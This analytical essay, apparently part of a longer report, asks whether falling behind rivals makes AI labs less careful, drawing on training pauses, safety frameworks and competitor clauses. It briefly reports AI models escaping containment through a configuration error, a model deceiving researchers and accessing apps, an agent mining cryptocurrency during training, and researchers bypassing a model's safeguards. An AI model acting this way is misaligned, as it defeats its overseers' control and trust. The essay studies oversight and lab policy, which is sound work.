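OpenAI also halted some training for two weeks, Forlini (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. The halt affected reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. By then OpenAI had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest level of cyber risk in its safety framework, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Its largest planned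 run stayed on hold until 28 August. Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, said in August that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", according to Forkast.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in February Anthropic had withdrawn its commitment to pause. In August Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were good enough for it to continue, and OpenAI announced a halt days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic nevertheless paused its higher-risk training environments that summer.

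In September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, and resumed training on 1 October without giving the models internet access. It announced this on 23 October. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had described further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not checked the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

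In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. The model had tried to deceive researchers in internal tests, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in its place on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

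| Precaution | Rough delay |
|---|---|
| Required tests, at a thousandth of the cost of training | 4 to 8 hours |
| Required tests, at 1 per cent of the cost | 2 to 3 days |
| OpenAI's pause in September 2026 | Up to 11 days |
| OpenAI's halt after the Hugging Face breach | Up to 2 weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Dropping GPT-6.1 Astra | Up to 7 weeks |
| Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 | 6 months to a year |

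The figure for GPT-6.1 Astra is the time from the beginning of October to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. It is an upper limit, because OpenAI presumably spent part of that time on improvements it would have made anyway.

A delay of weeks can change the order of the leading labs. On the Artificial Analysis index, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65, GPT-6.2 Astra 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 60, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI's September model, GPT-6 Astra, scored about 57, so until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, its best public model was behind both Anthropic's and Google's.

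OpenAI gained about 5 points in the eleven weeks between its two Astra releases. At that pace, it would gain about 2 points in 25 days, the combined length of the two pauses. That could account for most of the 3-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, but only a ninth of the 18-point gap between Anthropic and Moonshot. Even these shares are overestimates, because the pauses covered only part of OpenAI's work and Anthropic paused some of its own.

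The estimate assumes that losing a week sets a lab back by only a week. If labs increasingly use their best models to build the next ones, a lab that pauses will also have to wait longer for the model it would use in later research, and the gap could grow after work resumes. OpenAI's recovery in November shows no sign of this so far.

### Did caution cost the lead, or did the lead pay for caution?

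These pauses may show that careful labs lose time, but they may also show that being ahead makes labs careful, which is close to saying that being behind makes them careless. Perhaps OpenAI and Anthropic stopped because they were at the front and had plenty of money, whereas a lab struggling to stay in business would have carried on.

A lead can allow a lab to pause, and the pause can then shrink the lead. A lab that is six weeks ahead can stop for two weeks and still be four weeks ahead. Someone who looks at the ranking afterwards sees the most careful lab in first place and may conclude that caution doesn't set a lab back, although the pause cut its lead by a third.

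The pauses are also an imperfect measure of caution. Both followed a failure of containment, so part of the lost time was due to earlier weak security. OpenAI had other reasons to stop, since investors and officials were watching and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public.

The September pause is some evidence that a lab can stop without a comfortable lead. OpenAI was roughly level with Anthropic, and it still halted training and gave up a planned release. The pause also seems to have ended when OpenAI had fixed the problems its agents found, rather than on a preset date. But the pause lasted only 11 days, and a company raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion has a financial cushion even when it isn't ahead.

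Measuring how much the pauses delayed releases would require the schedules that OpenAI and Anthropic had before the incidents. Finding out whether a lead made the pauses possible would require knowing how labs without a lead respond to an equally serious finding. Alibaba had such a finding when one of its agents began mining cryptocurrency during training. Knowing whether Alibaba stopped work, and for how long, would be more informative than another pause by a leading lab. Records of the decisions would also help if they showed whether managers' willingness to stop depended on how soon a rival would release its next model.

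A rival's surprise release during a lab's pause would be a good test. If the lab then resumed work before meeting the conditions it had set, that would be direct evidence that competitive pressure had made it less cautious.

### Does caution pay?

Some people at the careful labs deny that caution makes a lab lose ground in the long run. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was that "a safer technology makes more money". Fortune also linked Anthropic's safety research to its sales, because the researchers study problems that worry businesses, such as invented facts and prompt injection. Pichai told Google's staff in early 2023 that some of the company's most successful products hadn't been first to market but had earned users' trust over time.

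In the same article, Amodei was less optimistic than Clark. He compared his decision in 2022 to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would do better if they cooperated. In his view, the market rewards companies that take risks and punishes those that act responsibly.

Clark and Amodei can both be right, because they have different precautions in mind. A bank will pay for a model that ignores instructions hidden in an email, but holding back Claude to avoid starting a race was expensive because no customer pays a lab to do that.

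A cautious lab attracts researchers who care about safety and drives away some who want to see their work in use. Seven more OpenAI employees soon followed Amodei and his six co-founders to Anthropic, and its reputation for safety has presumably attracted others since. But Google lost De Freitas and Shazeer because it was too careful for them. Shazeer had helped to develop the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals. There are no figures on whether the gains or the losses matter more for capability.

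Failed launches seem to hurt a lab's position less than one might expect. Microsoft had to limit its Bing chatbot in February 2023 after some disturbing conversations, and both Bing and Google's Bard made factual mistakes in their first demonstrations, but both companies stayed in the race. ChatGPT also made many mistakes, yet it brought OpenAI more users and investment than any careful launch had brought its rivals.

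The three labs with the best safety grades also have some of the most capable models. This is the best argument that caution helps a lab compete, or at least does it little harm, but the labs' wealth could explain both results. Two of the three held back a chatbot in 2022, and the third released one first, but all three are rich. A rich lab can buy both safety tests and computing power, so it may do well on both counts even if every test slows it down. Google could afford to be late because search paid for everything else. A cautious start-up without Anthropic's investors might have closed in 2023, and it would then be missing from this comparison.

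If caution were a common reason for trailing, some of the trailing labs should have good safety grades, but none of the six does. Nothing in the records of Mistral, DeepSeek or xAI suggests that they fell behind because they spent too long on testing. Safe Superintelligence, which has chosen to release nothing, may be an exception, but it has no grade. The documented delays since 2023 amount to weeks, and they happened at a leading lab. Caution probably does hide part of any effect of being behind, as it does in the model where caution slows labs, but that part is likely to be small among the graded labs.

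## The same lab in different positions

Google and Meta are a good pair to compare, but their founders held different views of AI. Comparing Google with itself at an earlier date avoids that problem. Several labs have changed position since 2022, some more than once, so we can compare how each behaved before and after.

### What changes along with a lab's position

The earlier equation for recklessness can be extended to lab *i* at date *t*:

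*R*ᵢₜ = β*L*ᵢₜ + *a*ᵢ + λₜ + *w*ᵢₜ

Here *a* stands for everything fixed about the lab, including its founders' caution, λ for whatever affects all labs at that date, and *w* for everything else that changes at this one lab. Subtracting the earlier date from the later one gives

**Δ*R* = βΔ*L* + Δλ + Δ*w***

The fixed part cancels out, but Δλ still includes any new law or industry-wide trend, and Δ*w* still includes new managers, a stronger model or a scandal.

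Suppose a lab slips from first place to four months behind, and its recklessness rises by 3 points. That looks like 0.75 points for each month of lag. But if recklessness also rose by 2 points at labs that kept their places, only 1 point is left to attribute to the lag, or 0.25 per month. If the lab also changed its chief executive in the same period, that point may be due to the new chief executive instead.

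Timing is another problem, because a lab decides how long to test a model weeks or months before the release changes its position. A lab that rushes out a model because it is behind may be leading as soon as the model is out, and an analyst who uses its position on the release date will record it as a leader that rushed.

### Google behind and in front

Google changed quickly after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. In January 2023 the New York Times reported on a company presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI products. In April, Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led Google's work on AI governance, had overruled members of her team who evaluated the chatbot Bard and found it was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the list of risks and passed it to senior managers, who chose a limited, experimental launch.

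Google had the same chief executive, controlling founders and advertising business as in the autumn, so none of these can explain the change. This is probably the best single case for the lost-ground claim. But Google also learned from ChatGPT's success that people would put up with a chatbot's mistakes, and a lab that had stayed level with OpenAI would have learned the same.

Two years later Google was in the lead and still fell short on safety transparency. Its Gemini 2.5 Pro, released on 25 March 2025, ranked first on the Epoch index, which Epoch calculated retrospectively. Google published a short safety document about three weeks later and explained that the first release had been experimental. In August, 60 British members of Parliament accused it of breaking a transparency promise it had made at an international summit in Seoul.

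Judged by the labs' positions at the release date, this counts against the distance claim, because the leading lab published late. However, Google had spent two years trying to catch up and presumably planned the release while it was still behind. The race was also close, since OpenAI's o3 followed within about three weeks. The episode is consistent with all three claims, so it is poor evidence for any of them.

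### OpenAI under pressure

According to The Decoder, OpenAI was reported in April 2025 to have cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. The Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week to test a forthcoming model, whereas GPT-4 was tested for about six months. OpenAI disputed that it had compromised on safety, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025).

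OpenAI had no close rival when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. By April 2025 it had several, and Google had just overtaken it. OpenAI cut its testing time as rivals caught up, which fits the neck-and-neck claim. The distance claim can't explain the cut, because OpenAI was at or near the front throughout.

Other things changed in those two years, though. OpenAI had automated more of its tests, and a week of automated testing may cover more than a week of manual work. It was also releasing models more often, so each differed less from the one before. But the models were more capable, which is a reason to test for longer. The lab had also lost senior safety researchers and dissolved its team on superintelligent AI.

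A second episode began when Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. About two weeks later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" and told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives overruled some employees who wanted to postpone the release.

Some OpenAI staff asked for more time on GPT-5.2, reportedly to improve the model rather than to finish safety tests. OpenAI published a safety document for the model on the day of its release. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's consumer products, said the model had been in development for months and the code red wasn't the reason for the date. OpenAI freed up resources by delaying advertising and some new AI agents. A lab in a hurry can therefore save time on things other than safety, so announcing that it is hurrying doesn't show that it tested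 less.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 varied more than its position did. It slowed its research weeks after reportedly breaking up its preparedness team, a report it disputes. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the added urgency of the company's safety work to the Hugging Face breach, signs that its next model might be dangerous, and rapid progress in its research. All of these belong in Δ*w*, and they probably explain more of the change in conduct than a shift of a point or two on a capability index does.

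### Meta and xAI change places

Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index between the Winter 2025 and Summer 2026 editions, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The table shows all five trailing labs that appear in both editions. The last column is a rough judgement, because new models changed the capability ranking several times between the two editions.

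| Lab | Winter score | Summer score | Change | Capability position, autumn 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Better |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | Unclear |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | Probably better |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Probably worse, with a recovery in July |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | Worse |

In autumn 2025 Meta's best public model was Llama 4, which several Chinese models had overtaken. Meta released the much stronger Muse Spark in April 2026. xAI's Grok 4 was among the leaders in July 2025, but by the following spring other labs had moved ahead and Elon Musk was rebuilding the company. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten by April 2026.

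Meta gained ground and its grade improved, while xAI and DeepSeek lost ground and their grades fell, as both the distance claim and the lost-ground claim predict. Z.ai lost 0.24 points, exactly the average loss across the five labs, so although it seems to be an exception, it counts neither for nor against the claims once the common decline is removed. Guessing at random would get the other three labs right one time in eight, and the evidence on xAI's position is weak.

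Meta had other reasons to improve. It had put a new manager, Alexandr Wang, in charge of AI. Muse Spark needed more protection than Llama 4 because it was more capable. Legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, and the institute connects them with the fuller safety frameworks that Meta and four other labs published. The experts also credited Meta with more internal and external tests. All of this could have happened even if being closer to the front did not make Meta more careful.

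xAI's fall partly reflects its silence. It failed to return the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition, and its grade for information sharing went from C to D. That is worth about 0.17 points overall, a third of the decline. The institute also added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on safety incidents and one on military use. The first made Grok's sexualised images count directly.

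### What safety frameworks say about rivals

Labs also write down how they plan to respond to competitors. A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. Some frameworks contain a *competitor clause*, which lets the developer relax a safeguard because of what rivals have done or how close they are.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues examined these clauses in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (2025), written for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British nonprofit. Of the thirteen organisations that had published frameworks by October 2025, at least six explicitly or implicitly compared their own risks with those of competitors' models. The table uses Anthropic's July 2026 version and, for the others, the wording that Williams and colleagues examined.

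| Lab | Date of version | How rivals' models affect the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 2026 | Its commitments to delay a highly capable model depend on its lead and on rivals' safeguards |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may lower safeguards if a rival's dangerous model lacks comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It may lower security for a model that can do little more than public models with weaker security |
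| Meta | February 2025 | A model is "critical" only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools |

Meta had published a more detailed framework by June 2026, so its wording may have changed. In May 2026, OpenAI still described its framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). But by August it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

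The clauses differ in strength. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025) lets the company relax its safeguards only after rigorously confirming that a rival has a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, and only if the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to show that they are. Critics singled out the clause despite these conditions, Fortune (2025) reported. Microsoft and Amazon only describe what they take into account, and the "existing tools" in Amazon's framework may or may not include rival models.

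In February 2025, Google DeepMind added a sentence saying that its adoption of some protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September but kept a narrower comparison with public models. OpenAI had the strongest model on both dates, so Google's position doesn't explain why it added the sentence and then removed it.

All three leading labs have a competitor clause, compared with three of the ten other organisations. If such clauses were a sign of recklessness, this would count against the distance claim. But four of the trailing labs have no framework, so they have no rules that would need such an exception.

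### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic has changed its rules on rivals the most. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, required it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety procedures could handle, according to PC Gamer. The policy allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and after consulting the government. In October 2024 Anthropic added a broader exception. If another developer passed or was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards and would then press the US government to regulate.

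Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, went further. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy tied each level of capability to the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable. The new one separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. An appendix sets out when Anthropic will still delay a model because of danger. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the commitments are as follows.

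| Anthropic's situation | Commitment |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead |
| All rivals with comparable models have strong safeguards | Delay until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| It has no clear lead, and a rival lacks strong safeguards | None, though Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause |

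Anthropic promises that if it has a clear lead, it will wait "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". These commitments cover only models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that come with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Anthropic counts as leading only if it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, so doubt about a rival's progress weakens the commitment.

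This company policy closely matches the neck-and-neck claim. The promise is firmest when Anthropic has a wide lead, and it lapses when rivals catch up. Even if America's lead over China grew, the promise wouldn't apply while OpenAI or Google was also close to having such a model.

Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that one-sided commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic was near the front in February 2026, so it can't have made the change because it was far behind. Its models were also becoming more capable, which made it more likely that the old promise would soon force an expensive pause. Without a record of the internal discussion, we can't tell how much each of these reasons mattered.

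By the policy's own explanation, Anthropic relaxed the rule because of what rivals might do. If a careful lab paused while others carried on, Anthropic argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation hasn't arisen yet.

The experts who graded the AI Safety Index thought this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. They are not neutral, as several of them have significant concerns about advanced AI, according to Axios. But the pattern extends beyond Anthropic. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all expressed support in 2026 for the option of slowing or pausing development, but only if other companies and countries stopped at the same time.

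### The defence based on marginal risk

The companies' main defence is that their models add little danger if others have already released something equally dangerous. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds beyond what other developers' models already pose. If anyone can get help with a cyberattack from an unprotected model, a second lab that blocks the same help loses customers and time without making the world much safer. Anthropic and OpenAI both give a version of this argument in their frameworks.

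The argument is especially convenient for a trailing lab. Under Meta's 2025 wording, a lab that always releases weaker models than the leader might never have a "critical" one, because a catastrophe could nearly always happen with another lab's model. The same model might have counted as critical a year earlier. The lab's own rules would then require fewer safeguards because it is behind, without any panic or pressure to catch up, and this isn't reckless if the danger really is lower.

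The danger a trailing lab's model adds depends on what attackers can already use. Suppose the leading model has a dangerous ability at level 10, but safeguards limit attackers to level 3. If a trailing lab releases a level 6 model with no safeguards, it doubles the level available to attackers. If another lab then releases an unprotected level 5 model, it may add nothing. A trailing lab therefore can't justify weak safeguards just by pointing to a stronger model that is well protected.

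Even the second trailing lab's case depends on three conditions that Williams and colleagues consider doubtful. Attackers must know about the more dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. The third condition is the least likely, since two models with different strengths may help an attacker more than either would alone.

The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives harmful medical advice in one conversation in a million, the harm grows with the number of conversations. A popular lab that copies the low standards of a small rival exposes far more people than the rival did. For loss of control, Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each have a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99 per cent, nearly double.

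A lab also has to judge its rival correctly, which is difficult because even its own models can be hard to assess. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. It knows much less about competitors, who may keep some of their safeguards secret. A lab under commercial pressure also has an incentive to overestimate a rival's model and underestimate the rival's safeguards, since both mistakes allow it to save money.

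Small increases in risk can also compound. If ten labs in turn accept a 5 per cent increase in total risk, the total rises by 63 per cent, although every lab can call its own share small. OpenAI's promise to stay stricter than the rival limits this, because the company can't drop to the lowest standard, but the least careful lab still determines how far OpenAI may lower its own.

Williams and colleagues also doubt that courts would always accept the defence. They imagine a worker who falls ill after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the illness. Each owner could say that its own mine made no difference, but some legal systems would hold all of them liable.

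### Written rules and actual conduct

A competitor clause is good evidence that a lab considers its rivals when it sets its safety rules, but much weaker evidence that the lab will test less when it falls behind. Most of the six clauses concern models that others have released, not how far behind the lab is, and a leading lab can use them as soon as a careless rival comes close. A lab may also never use its clause, and a lab without one can rewrite its framework.

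In 2026, a few weeks after dropping its old pause commitment, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from general release because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes how Dario Amodei cited that delay in October when he answered criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Amodei acknowledged that people could suggest ulterior motives for such decisions, but the delay still shows that a lab can act cautiously soon after loosening a promise.

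Calvin's list of complaints included a remark by Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place". If the company's managers believe this, they have a reason to hurry whenever they lose the lead, and they can see hurrying as part of their safety work. Managers at a lab that cares only about profit wouldn't need that justification. But the remark may mean only that a leading lab has more influence over laws and industry standards.

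The appendix on competitors may soon have its first test. Anthropic activated part of its policy in November 2026, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written summary of a Financial Times report. If Anthropic has concluded that one of its models crosses the threshold for automated research, the commitments on delay would apply. OpenAI caught up with Anthropic on the Epoch index that month, so Anthropic would struggle to show that no competitor was close. Its obligation to wait would then depend on how it rated its rivals' safeguards. If it relied heavily on a marginal-risk argument to justify going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the risk report.

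## Comparisons that could isolate the effect

Google in 2023, OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 all changed their conduct while their competitive positions were changing, but in each case something else was changing too. A better comparison would hold those other factors fixed, and at least six designs could partly do so. They need different data and tend to fail for different reasons.

### One lab before and after a rival's launch

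A rival's launch can change a lab's position overnight, on a date the lab doesn't choose. An analyst can compare the lab's releases just before and just after the launch by counting how many days outside testers had with each model and how many days passed between its release and its safety report. The comparison assumes that neither number would have changed without the rival's launch.

Some of the data already exist. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* collects published figures on how long outsiders had to test new models. The table uses two launches, DeepSeek's R1 on 20 January 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025. It uses one tester per lab, METR for OpenAI and the British government's AI Security Institute for Anthropic.

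| Release | Tester | Time for testing | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Before R1 |
| OpenAI GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | After R1 |
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | After R1 |
| OpenAI GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 21 days | After R1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | 7 days at most | Before Gemini 3 |
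| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days | Tests began before Gemini 3, release came after |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days | After Gemini 3 |

After R1, METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from 6 days to an average of 14, although OpenAI's lead had shrunk, which counts against the neck-and-neck claim. After Gemini 3, the institute's time with Anthropic's models fell from about a week to three working days, which supports the claim.

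Neither result is reliable. Before R1, OpenAI had also given outside experts about two and a half months with GPT-4o. Including that model raises the earlier average from 6 days to about 40, so access time falls steeply after R1 instead of rising. The choice of tester matters just as much. In April 2025 METR had at least 15 days with o3, while some testers reportedly had less than a week with a forthcoming OpenAI model. A year later SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had 8 days with GPT-5.5, while OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its longest period of outside access was between two and three weeks.

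The figures need checking. miclchen had Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the table, do the research and then spot-checked the results. Many releases are missing because nobody disclosed the testing time, and a tester with seven days of access may not work on the model for all seven.

The delay before a safety report is easier to measure, except when there is no report. Google took about three weeks to publish one for Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI still hadn't published one for Grok 4 about a week after its launch (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it wouldn't publish one for GPT-4.1. An analyst can't average the delays when some reports don't exist, but she can use survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. As of 17 July 2025, Grok 4 would count as a delay of at least a week.

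The most likely reason this design would fail is that a lab's models change along with its position, and a stronger model needs more testing. Analysts could avoid picking the launches that suit them by publishing a selection rule in advance, such as counting every launch that takes first place on the Epoch index.

### Many releases, few labs

The table has seven releases but only two labs. Collecting more releases wouldn't solve this problem. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases over eight years, all from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Releases from the same lab resemble each other because the same people make them under the same rules. If *n* is the number of releases, *m* the number per lab and ρ the correlation between releases from the same lab, the data are worth only about

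*n*/(1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent releases in a comparison between labs. With 375 releases, about 94 per lab and a ρ of 0.5, that is roughly eight.

Comparing each lab with itself over time removes the effect of its fixed traits, but the small number of labs still limits the conclusion. Suppose one of nine labs loses ground and then cuts its testing more than any of the others. Even if position had no effect, that lab would have the biggest cut one time in nine. Researchers usually want a result that chance would produce less than one time in twenty, which would require more than twenty labs if only one lost ground. If two of the nine lost ground and made the two biggest cuts, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 36.

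It also helps to observe several labs losing ground at different times. If a lab that loses ground is equally likely to cut or increase testing, the chance that five such labs all cut it is 1 in 32. But a small effect won't show up in all five, so this approach can only detect a large one.

A change in one lab's position also affects its competitors. When Google overtakes OpenAI, Google's own position improves and Anthropic's may get worse, so no lab near the front is unaffected. If OpenAI and Anthropic both cut their testing in response, subtracting Anthropic's change from OpenAI's will remove most of the effect the analyst is trying to measure.

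### Products in which the same lab leads and trails

A lab can be first in video generation and third in coding. Comparing the two products in the same month keeps the chief executive, the owners, the budget and the political climate the same. In the equation for lab *i* at date *t*, the terms *a*, λ and *w* all cancel, which leaves

Δ*R* = βΔ*L* + Δ*h*

where Δ*L* is the difference in lag between the two products and Δ*h* is any difference in how the lab would treat them if it led in both. The design assumes that Δ*h* is zero. The data would be the tests listed in each product's safety document, the time outsiders had with it, and its results under identical attacks.

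OpenAI's April 2025 releases show how the assumption can fail. In one week it released o3, which METR had tested, and GPT-4.1, for which it published no safety report because it was "not a frontier model", according to Fortune. GPT-4.1 was less capable than o3 and so probably needed less testing, but an analyst who overlooked this might conclude that OpenAI neglects its weaker products. Products in which a lab trails will often be less dangerous because they are less capable, and this is the most likely way for the design to fail.

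The law can also treat two products differently. GovAI found that image, audio and real-time video features seem to face greater regulatory barriers in Europe than text features do. Some products may have no record of their own, because Google said it would publish a fuller safety report only "once per model family".

Moving staff between products could even reverse the result. If a lab takes testers off its leading video model to hurry out a coding model, the video model gets less testing because the lab is behind in coding, and the analyst would see more care where the lab trails.

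The best comparisons would pair systems with similar hazards. For example, a coding agent and a web-browsing agent can both follow malicious instructions hidden in a document, so outsiders could attack them in the same way and compare the failure rates.

### Shocks from outside

Three outside events look like natural experiments at first.

| Event | Effect on position | What else changed | What it could show |
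|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Brought a Chinese rival closer to the American labs | Federal policy, investors' expectations, training methods | A rough test of the neck-and-neck claim |
| Suspension of Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Took Anthropic's strongest public model off the market for nearly three weeks | Government scrutiny, safeguards, a rival's release | Very little about position |
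| US chip controls, since October 2022 | Held Chinese labs back | Computing power, money, politics in both countries | The effect of the controls as a whole |

R1 is the best of the three comparisons because OpenAI's lead shrank for a reason unrelated to its caution. DeepSeek's model came close to OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests, and DeepSeek released its weights. Sam Altman responded that OpenAI would bring some releases forward. That fits the neck-and-neck claim, although an earlier release doesn't have to mean less testing.

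But Donald Trump took office on the day DeepSeek's R1 came out and revoked an executive order that had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. A lab that tested less that spring could have been reacting to either event. DeepSeek also published its training method, so other labs could build reasoning models faster even if they felt no pressure.

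The change of government affected all American labs, so comparing labs that R1 threatened to different degrees could help separate its effect from R1's. Meta had the most to lose because it was the best-known American developer of open-weight models. In July 2024 it published a long paper on Llama 3.1 with a detailed section on safety. Its document for Llama 4, in April 2025, was about as short as Google's for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Fortune reported that safety experts criticised it too. We would expect this if R1 had made Meta hurry, but Meta is only one lab, and it may have had less to say about a model that disappointed many users.

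**The suspension of Fable 5** looks like a cleaner shock because it has exact dates. Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using it and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Claude Opus 4.8 was then Anthropic's best public model until Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

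Anthropic still had the model, though, so it hadn't become less capable. The suspension was also too short to change how Anthropic tested its next model. The cause of the suspension was related to caution too, since the order followed a report in which Amazon researchers had got round Fable 5's safeguards. However, Anthropic said weaker models could find the same software flaws.

The government also determined part of the outcome. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but flags more harmless requests. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Counting safeguards would therefore measure the government's demands, even though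 the count would make Anthropic look more careful after its setback. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a "fragile truce", so the pressure continued after the suspension.

OpenAI isn't a clean comparison either, because it limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request that same month. Google may be more useful, because its strongest rival's best model left the market for reasons unrelated to Google. An analyst could check whether Google then slowed any planned release. But Google had also just seen that the government could force a model off the market, and that could have slowed a release too.

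**Chip controls** can't isolate the effect of being behind, because a lab with fewer chips has less computing power for testing too. The US government also chose its targets for political reasons, and Beijing responded with policies of its own. Studying the controls could still show whether they make Chinese labs less careful.

Researchers lack the data to answer even that question. The Future of Life Institute found no public mention of outside safety testing before release at DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud, and Z.ai said it had commissioned none for the model under review. If a lab did no outside testing before the controls, it can't do less afterwards. Researchers would need an outcome that could get worse, such as how often each new model complies with dangerous requests.

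A better shock would be a mundane technical one, such as a fire at a data centre. It might delay one lab's training run by two months without changing what regulators or investors think about the lab's caution. The lab would lose some money, but insurance might cover much of it. Labs rarely announce such delays, so researchers would need access to internal schedules.

### Executives who move between labs

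Economists have used people who change jobs to separate managers from companies. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed about 500 top managers through roughly 600 large American firms. Each manager had spent at least three years at each of two or more firms. They estimated

policy = year + firm + the firm's finances + manager + error

Researchers can't separate a manager's influence from her firm's if she stays there for the whole period. But if she moves and the new firm starts to behave like the old one, the similarity probably has something to do with her.

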